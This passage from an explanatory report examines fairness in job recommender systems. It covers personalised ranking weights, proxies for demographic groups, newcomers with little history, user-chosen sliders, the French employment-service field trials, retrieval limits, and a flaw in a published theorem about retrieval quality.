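The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm to job seekers. NDCG rewards a list for including jobs that people had clicked on, bookmarked or replied to, and they could do that only with jobs they had found on the existing site. XING's data on recruiters were so sparse that the researchers trained the recruiter model on job seekers' behaviour in reverse. Only about 55% of those pairs overlapped with real recruiter data, so the experiment can't show how well the method balances the two sides' real interests. The experiment measured fairness between German and foreign jobs, and between premium and ordinary subscriptions,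 rather than between demographic groups.

### When behaviour stands in for group membership

Even if a site never records anyone's sex or race, the weights it gives each person can depend on traits that correlate with sex or race. For example, LinkedIn's cohorts could use language and job title, and Pinterest's model uses a detailed summary of each person's interests.

Suppose 60% of the minority and 20% of the majority in the two-job example share some habit, such as searching late at night. The site shows job B to everyone with the habit and job A to everyone else. Whether this helps depends on why people differ:

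| Change in utility compared with showing everyone job A | Preferences depend on group | Preferences go with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Minority users with the habit (12% of all users) | +0.039 each | +0.039 each |
| Majority users with the habit (16% of all users) | −0.066 each | +0.039 each |
| Average over all users | −0.006 | +0.011 |

The site applies the same rule whether preferences depend on group or go with the habit, and the habit predicts group membership equally well in both cases. If preferences depend on group, the site is in effect using the habit to identify minority members, and most of the people it picks are not in the minority. If they go with the habit, the site is matching what people want, and the correlation with group is a side effect.

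A site doesn't need group data to find out which case applies. It can show job A to a random half of the people with the habit and job B to the rest, then compare the two halves on an outcome they value. Causal trees do much the same thing.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley explain that when a company uses group data but hides it from the live system, the system can narrow a gap between groups only by relying on other features that correlate with group membership. If those features predict membership almost perfectly, the system still ends up treating the groups differently. If they predict it only partly, the system favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, including some who don't belong to it, and passes over members who don't resemble the rest.

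They argue that openly using group membership would reduce accuracy less than relying on a stand-in such as hair length. An employer could set a separate cut-off score for each group and reach the same balance between groups, while still choosing the highest-scoring candidates within each one. Relying on a stand-in disturbs the order of candidates within each group.

Ranking weights could go to the wrong people in a similar way. On JobLeads, 23% of women and 15% of men looked for part-time jobs. Suppose a site with the same rates and equal numbers of men and women gave the weights meant for women to everyone who looked for part-time jobs. About 39% of the people who got those weights would be men, and 77% of women wouldn't get them.

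The argument is weaker for a site that learns personal weights without group data or a group target. Hair length has nothing to do with how well someone does a job, but looking for part-time work may well affect what someone wants from a list of jobs. Separate cut-offs keep the order of candidates within each group, which is useful when the scores measure merit. Group-specific weights have no similar advantage, because they ignore differences within each group.

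A site would still need some group data, perhaps from volunteers, to check whether personal weights harm any group. It could then compare how each group fares under personal and shared weights.

### People with little history

Personal weights based on behaviour work worst for new users. Rus and colleagues limited their data to users who had clicked on, bookmarked or replied to at least 20 jobs, so their results provide little evidence about newcomers. Instagram's formula treats everyone with no record of an action the same way.

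Sites commonly deal with short histories by pulling each person's estimate towards the average. A job site might estimate how often someone applies after clicking as

(the person's applications + 50 × average rate) / (the person's clicks + 50)

If people apply after 10% of their clicks on average, the site estimates a rate of 13% for someone with 2 applications from 5 clicks and 34% for someone with 80 applications from 200 clicks. Both have applied after 40% of their clicks, but the site treats the person with only 5 clicks as nearly average.

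This caution is reasonable, because five clicks could easily mislead. But it means newcomers mostly keep the shared weights, which may favour the majority. People who browse the site for years get lists that fit them, while someone who loses a job and needs work within two months may leave before the site has much data on them. If one group has more newcomers than another, personal weights could widen the gap between the groups.

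### What past clicks record

A person's history also depends on which jobs the site showed them. In the two-job example, the shared weights show everyone job A. Users in both groups then click 30% of the time and apply 4% of the time, or 7.5 clicks per application. If the site had shown them job B, the same people would have made 1.5 clicks per application. A system that inferred preferences from these histories would conclude that minority users like browsing, when their many clicks per application came from the job they were shown. It might then raise their click weight and keep showing them A.

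Kuaishou's shopping search has a version of this problem. Its training program learns from items that earlier versions of the search displayed, so it can't learn that someone would have bought an item they never saw.

LinkedIn and Pinterest reduce the problem by randomising the settings. Some minority users would then see job B, and the site could observe how they responded. But to estimate how new weights would perform, Pinterest uses only the random requests where the chosen combination happens to match the one the new model would pick. With 49 equally likely combinations, that excludes about 98% of the random requests. Random settings also give some people worse lists, which is more serious for someone who needs a job than for someone looking at pictures.

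A site that randomises the weights still has to decide what to measure. It can learn which weights bring a person back or lead to more applications, but not which weights that person would have chosen.

### Letting people choose

People could tell the site what they want, which would help most where their behaviour is ambiguous. The contented browser and the person with little free time may have identical records but would choose different settings, and neither would have to explain why.

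*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Twitter/X feeds. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 values from psychology, such as caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. Users could give each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system ranked posts by the weighted sum of their scores. A job recommender uses the same kind of formula, with predicted actions in place of values.

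In the first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from posts in their own timelines. One feed kept Twitter's order, and the other put posts expressing a particular value first. When asked which feed reflected the value more, participants were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could change only one slider, some up to five, and some all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings, which tested whether they could see the effect of their choices. Those who had changed one slider succeeded 73% of the time, and those who had changed more than one succeeded 62%.

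The settings seem to have reflected participants' personal values. Among the 47 participants who could change every slider, settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with answers to a questionnaire about those values. The order of their new feeds had almost no correlation with the order of Twitter's. Participants with more sliders didn't report significantly more effort, though some complained of "too many options to choose from".

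A job site that weighs only clicks and applications would need one slider, because only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. The slider might run from "jobs to explore" to "jobs I'd apply for". To keep the choice simple, a site with ten predictions could group them or let people adjust only the two or three that most affect the ranking.

A slider can't correct the site's predictions. The person who expects rejection and wants to find jobs she would apply for might move it all the way towards applications. If the site still predicts only a 4% chance that she'll apply for the senior post, moving the slider will push that post further down.

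Some social networks already let people choose how their feed works. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention Bluesky, where users can subscribe to different ranking algorithms, and Skyfeed and Graze, two tools for building custom feeds. On Mastodon, people can choose between servers with different rules. Elsewhere, some people try to influence the algorithm, for example by liking other posts so that unwanted ones appear less often.

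The Twitter experiments don't show how many people, or which people, would use sliders without being asked, because the researchers paid the participants and required everyone in the second experiment to move at least one slider. The participants had also completed more than 250 tasks on a research platform, so they were probably more comfortable with unfamiliar screens than many job seekers are. Recognising a feed also doesn't show that a person benefits from it.

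The slider would help less if few people used it. If 10% of minority users in the two-job example chose their own ideal weights and the rest kept seeing job A, the minority's average utility would rise only from 0.066 to 0.070. If confident or experienced users were the most likely to move the slider, the people the default served worst might gain the least.

Controls could even make the default worse for minority users who keep it. Suppose half the minority users set their own weights, and the site tunes the default only on the people who still use it. The default would move closer to the majority's ideal, as if those minority users had left the site. The site could avoid this by still tuning the default for everyone, including people who set their own weights.

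The site could also ask every new user to choose between two short lists of real vacancies, one ranked mainly by predicted clicks and the other mainly by predicted applications. More people would probably answer than would look for a slider in the settings, and the site would learn something about them before they had any history. It would need to ask again from time to time, because someone who was just browsing in March may need a job by June.

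## Would changing other parts of the system help more than changing the weights?

Changing other parts of the system would probably help more, at least when the aim is to find people jobs they can get. In tests on past data from the French employment service, better weights helped, but a better model with more information helped far more. Whether such changes would also narrow gaps between demographic groups is unclear, because results from the French field trials weren't reported by group. Weights also have no effect on jobs that retrieval never fetched or on outcomes that no model predicts.

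### What an application reveals

A weighted sum of predicted clicks and applications rewards behaviour, which Bied and colleagues argue is a poor measure of what a job is worth. In their model, as in the simpler one described earlier, people apply only if the gain from a job is large enough to justify the cost, given their chances. Call the amount by which the gain exceeds that threshold the surplus. The value of seeing a vacancy is then

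value = chance of getting the job after applying × average of max(0, surplus)

where the average runs over differences in taste that the site can't observe. Application data show how often the surplus is positive, but not how large it is or whether applicants get the job. Clicks have no value of their own in this model.

The surplus is invisible, but the researchers found a way round that. They assume that the unobserved tastes follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. If d is the typical surplus for a vacancy, measured in units of the spread of those tastes, then

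chance of an application, a = e^d / (1 + e^d)

average of max(0, surplus) = log(1 + e^d)

The first line means that 1 − a = 1 / (1 + e^d), so the second line equals −log(1 − a). The site can therefore score a vacancy using two things it can predict:

score = p × −log(1 − a)

where p is the chance of getting the job after applying.

In the two-job example, people apply for job A 4% of the time and for job B 10% of the time. Suppose an applicant has a 15% chance of getting A and a 5% chance of getting B. A then scores 0.15 × −log(0.96) = 0.0061 and B scores 0.05 × −log(0.90) = 0.0053. A ranks first, although people apply for it less than half as often as for B.

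Ranking by the overall chance of a hire, p × a, gives the same order here. The two methods differ noticeably only when people apply often. For example, a job with a 50% chance of an application and a 10% chance of success produces slightly fewer hires than one with chances of 20% and 26% (0.050 against 0.052). It still gets the higher score (0.069 against 0.058), because a job that attracts half the people who see it probably offers them a large gain. In the French trials, people applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, so ranking by predicted hires would have been almost as good.

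The formula also has no weights to tune. Its logarithm is log(p) + log(−log(1 − a)), where both terms count equally, so a majority can't shift the weighting towards its own preferences as it can with clicks and applications.

### Two trials with French job seekers

The researchers tested several rankings on real users in south-eastern France in March 2022 and June 2023. For the first trial, they invited 102,314 job seekers by email, and 18,947 took part. For the second, they invited 150,000, and 30,973 took part. Each participant saw ten vacancies from a ranking chosen at random. Both trials included a list based on search criteria and one based on predicted hires, but no group went without recommendations.

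The first trial also tested three blends. Each started from a pool of vacancies that did well on at least one of the two rankings, kept the top quarter, half or three quarters by predicted hires, and sorted those by search criteria. For the second trial, the researchers built a model that predicts applications and an enriched hiring model that also uses predicted applications and the match with search criteria.

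The table compares each list with the search-criteria list in the same trial. The last column shows the average score of each list's vacancies as a share of the best possible average. The researchers estimated these scores after the second trial and didn't use the scoring formula to rank any of the lists.

| List | Clicks (percentage points) | Applications (percentage points) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
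| **First trial** | | | |
| Predicted hires | +0.46 | +0.07 | – |
| Blend, top quarter | +0.43 | +0.05 | – |
| Blend, top half | +0.64 | +0.07 | – |
| Blend, top three quarters | +0.18 | +0.04 | – |
| **Second trial** | | | |
| Predicted hires | +0.75 | +0.09 | 63% |
| Predicted hires, different learning method | +1.00 | +0.22 | 61% |
| Predicted applications | +1.28 | +0.38 | 83% |
| Enriched hiring model | +1.17 | +0.29 | 91% |
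| Blend of enriched model and search criteria | +1.14 | +0.22 | 73% |

In the first trial, participants clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies in the search-criteria list, so the middle blend raised clicks by about 15%. But its lead over the pure hiring list was smaller than the margin of error, and none of the differences in applications was significant at the 5% level. The results were clearer in the second trial, where the application model and the enriched hiring model each produced roughly twice as many applications as the search-criteria list.

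Hires were too rare to settle anything. The first trial led to three. The published rates for the second imply about 30, from roughly 310,000 recommendations, with only about one in the search-criteria group. (The paper's text gives that group's rate as 0.42 per thousand recommendations, but its tables give 0.42 per 10,000, which fits the other figures.)

The estimated values therefore depend heavily on the model. By that measure, the search-criteria list reached 24% of the best possible value and the enriched model reached 91%. However, their recorded hiring rates were almost identical. With so few hires this could easily be chance, but actual hires don't yet confirm the ranking in the last column.

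The paper doesn't report effects by sex, age or any other demographic group for either trial. A larger trial should help, since it is designed to check whether the effects differ between men and women. *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France* (Nathan, 2025) describes a plan to send weekly recommendations for much of a year in an experiment covering about 500,000 job seekers. The trial is due to end in December 2026, and its registration gives no results. According to Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, the same research team has planned field tests of fairness adjustments but has not run them.

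### Better weights or better models?

Before the trials, the researchers compared several recommenders on past data. They checked how often the vacancy a person was hired for appeared in the recommender's top 100. With the employment service's fixed weights, this happened about 5% of the time. Choosing the best weights for the same criteria raised the figure, but to less than 20%. A neural network with more information about people and vacancies reached about 57.5%.

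This is the most direct comparison available, but it concerns weights on match criteria rather than on predicted clicks and applications. It also treats the job a person took as the right answer, even though a better job may have been available to them.

The service's weights seem to differ from what job seekers care about. When the researchers estimated weights from applications in transport and logistics, geography counted about as much as occupation, but the service gives geography less than a third of the weight it gives occupation. The researchers' estimates are rough because they come from only 869 applicants.

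Better targeting may still do little for employment overall. In another French trial, reported by Gurgand, the recommender steered job seekers towards firms that were likely to hire. Applications to those firms were 2.7 times as effective as those to the average firm, but people applied to them only slightly more often, and the rate at which people found short-term jobs rose by 1%.

### One formula for everyone

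The score is also a single formula shared by all users. Like a weighted sum, it reflects preferences such as wanting a short commute only if the predictions do, but it handles some other differences between people better. Someone with little free time applies less often, and the formula correctly treats that as a smaller net gain. Differences in units don't affect anyone's list. They do matter when the researchers average scores across people, because the researchers then assume that everyone's tastes have the same spread.

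Because the formula leaves out clicks, it ignores other differences between users. It doesn't count the enjoyment a contented employee gets from reading about interesting jobs, or the time a busy person loses on jobs she opens and rejects. If these differences divide two groups, the formula doesn't resolve their conflict.

The formula also assumes that people know their chances. The earlier job seeker applies for senior post A only 4% of the time because she expects rejection, but she would apply 12% of the time if she knew her real chances. If her true chance of getting it is 12%, A scores 0.0049 and falls below job B's 0.0053. But under the same model, A is worth about 0.011 to her, because when she does apply she gains more than she expects. It would be worth about 0.015 if she knew her chances. The recommender would therefore show fewer good jobs to a group that is too pessimistic about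 getting them.

Such pessimism seems to be common. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) identifies a large group of pessimistic French job seekers who search too little and aim too low. In a randomised experiment, a motivational message made people search harder and hold out for higher pay, and helped them return to work. Showing people their odds may not be enough. In the first recommender trial, participants who also saw star ratings for their chances of getting the top two vacancies were no more likely to apply.

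Ranking by hiring chances can also carry employers' discrimination into the recommendations. If employers in some field unfairly reject women, an accurate model gives women a lower chance of being hired there and moves those jobs down their lists. That may spare a woman a wasted application, but it also helps keep women out of the field. In the 2021 French simulation, ranking purely by hiring chances moved women's recommendations further from their stated criteria than it moved men's. The French hiring models also use age and sex as inputs, which could raise the disparate-treatment problem in the United States.

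Finally, the formula ranks vacancies for each person separately. If it sends hundreds of people to the same vacancy, their chances of getting it fall and the predictions become too high. To measure this effect, Nathan's trial sends the new recommendations to 25% of job seekers in some local markets and 90% in others.

### Jobs that never reach the ranking

The site fetches a set of jobs, a step called retrieval, before it computes any of these scores. If it fetches jobs by predicted clicks alone, it may fetch job A and miss job B. Minority users then see A whatever the weights are, and lose 37% of the value of their best job. Group-specific weights or a personal slider wouldn't help them.

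This worry is realistic. Hsu and colleagues say that companies often judge retrieval by a single outcome, such as clicks, and that a separate team may run it. Speed also limits what retrieval can do. The most accurate model in the French researchers' comparison took about 10 seconds to produce one person's recommendations, while the neural network took 0.07 seconds.

The enriched French model has this limit because it reorders only the 1,000 vacancies that the original hiring model ranks highest, according to *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers* (Bied, 2025). In the earlier data on transport and logistics, the vacancy that best matched a person's search criteria had a median rank of 3,093 in the original model's ranking. If the retrained version behaved similarly, the vacancy that best matched their criteria would have been removed before the second model could score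 it for more than half of those job seekers.

Strict filters can do even more damage. In the second trial, the employment service's live system found no vacancies for 15.4% of job seekers and fewer than ten for 49%. Loosening the filters could add vacancies to an empty list, which changing the weights can't do.

There is some evidence that matching treats men and women differently before anyone adjusts a weight. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2025) reports an audit of China's four largest job boards using profiles that were identical except for gender. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience, mainly because of how the boards matched the text of advertisements to the gender a new user had declared. The gaps are small, and the audit doesn't separate the effect of retrieval from that of later ranking.

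Removing information about gender from a system's representations of text can close a gap like this. Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, trained a system on 12 million vacancies and 900,000 CVs. It recommended lower-paid jobs to women until the researchers removed this information, after which the pay gap in recommendations disappeared. They tested this on existing data, not on live users, and equal pay in the recommended jobs doesn't show that each group got the jobs it valued most.

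A site could also fetch jobs in more than one way, taking perhaps 500 by predicted clicks and 500 by predicted applications. The first French trial used a combined pool like this but didn't compare it with a pool from one source.

### A flawed proof about retrieval

Hsu and colleagues try to quantify the harm from poor retrieval in their Theorem 3.3. They give a fetched job a score of 2 if the user would click on it and apply, and 1 if the user would only click on it. Retrieval quality is the highest score among each user's fetched jobs, averaged over users.

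The theorem compares the majority's users with the shared population, the mix of users found in both groups. Suppose retrieval quality is higher by more than ε for the majority's users. The theorem then states that, even with calibrated predictions and the majority's ideal weights, average utility is higher for the majority's users by at least

ε × the majority's smallest ideal weight

The proof doesn't establish this. It gives average utility an upper limit of γ × (largest weight) for the majority's users and (γ − ε) × (largest weight) in the shared population, where γ is a level of retrieval quality. It then subtracts the second limit from the first and uses the result as the actual difference. But if one flat costs at most €1,000 a month and another at most €800, the first isn't necessarily €200 more expensive, and it could even be cheaper.

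The theorem itself is also false as stated, because retrieval quality counts a click and an application equally while users may not. Suppose retrieval fetches one job for each user, and the majority's ideal weights are 0.6 for clicks and 0.4 for applications, as before:

| Field | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Retrieval quality | Worth to the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.180 |
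| Office work | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.196 |

In the earlier example of the shared population, construction workers were 60% of the majority and 36% of the shared population. Retrieval quality is then 0.3460 for the majority's users and 0.3436 for the shared population. The majority's users have an average utility of 0.1864, compared with 0.1902 in the shared population, so they are worse off by about 0.004, whereas the theorem implies that they should be better off by about 0.001.

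Defining retrieval quality as the highest expected utility among the fetched jobs fixes the problem. A site with calibrated predictions and ideal weights always shows the job with the highest expected utility, so any difference in quality is also the difference in utility. The broader conclusion, that no weights can give users more than the best job fetched, still holds. Hsu and colleagues didn't test different retrieval methods in their simulations, so they offer no evidence about how large the loss is in practice.

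### Mixed lists

A site could combine differently weighted rankings on the same page, perhaps by alternating between jobs from one with a high click weight and jobs from one with a high apply weight. The French blends instead applied one rule to the whole list.

The benefit of mixing jobs in one list depends on how people read it. Suppose a list has five jobs like A and five like B. If each job adds its own value and gets equal attention, each group gets just over 80% of what its best list would give. That is the same share it gets when the site alternates equally between A and B from one visit to the next. If people look through the whole list and only the best job matters, neither group loses anything.

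Most job seekers are probably somewhere in between. Someone who needs one suitable vacancy can skip five unsuitable ones, but someone reading on a phone may stop after the first two. The site could choose at random which kind of job comes first, so that neither group always has to scroll past the jobs the other prefers.

No published trial appears to have tested this kind of list on a job site and compared the results by demographic group. The weekly emails in the new French trial combine five of the best available vacancies with five good ones that the person hasn't yet received, so they mix familiar and new jobs rather than different weightings.

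### Outcomes that no model records

Two jobs with identical predictions get the same score under any set of weights, even if only one has a bullying manager. Some unrecorded preferences affect the predictions indirectly. If parents avoid advertisements that mention evening shifts, a model with the right information can learn to predict fewer applications from parents for those jobs. It can't learn this way about problems that people discover only after they start work.

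Hsu and colleagues suggest that companies interview or survey users and compare the answers by group, to learn what the current predictions leave out. This sounds sensible, but they give no evidence that it narrows a utility gap.

The new French trial will go beyond clicks and applications to measure earnings, time in work and whether jobs last more than six months. The researchers also plan to ask people who find work how satisfied they are, and to use the answers to predict how much other job seekers would value a vacancy. If one group answers the survey less often, those predictions could be less accurate for its members. And if a site added predicted satisfaction to a weighted sum, it would need another weight, which could again suit one group better than another.
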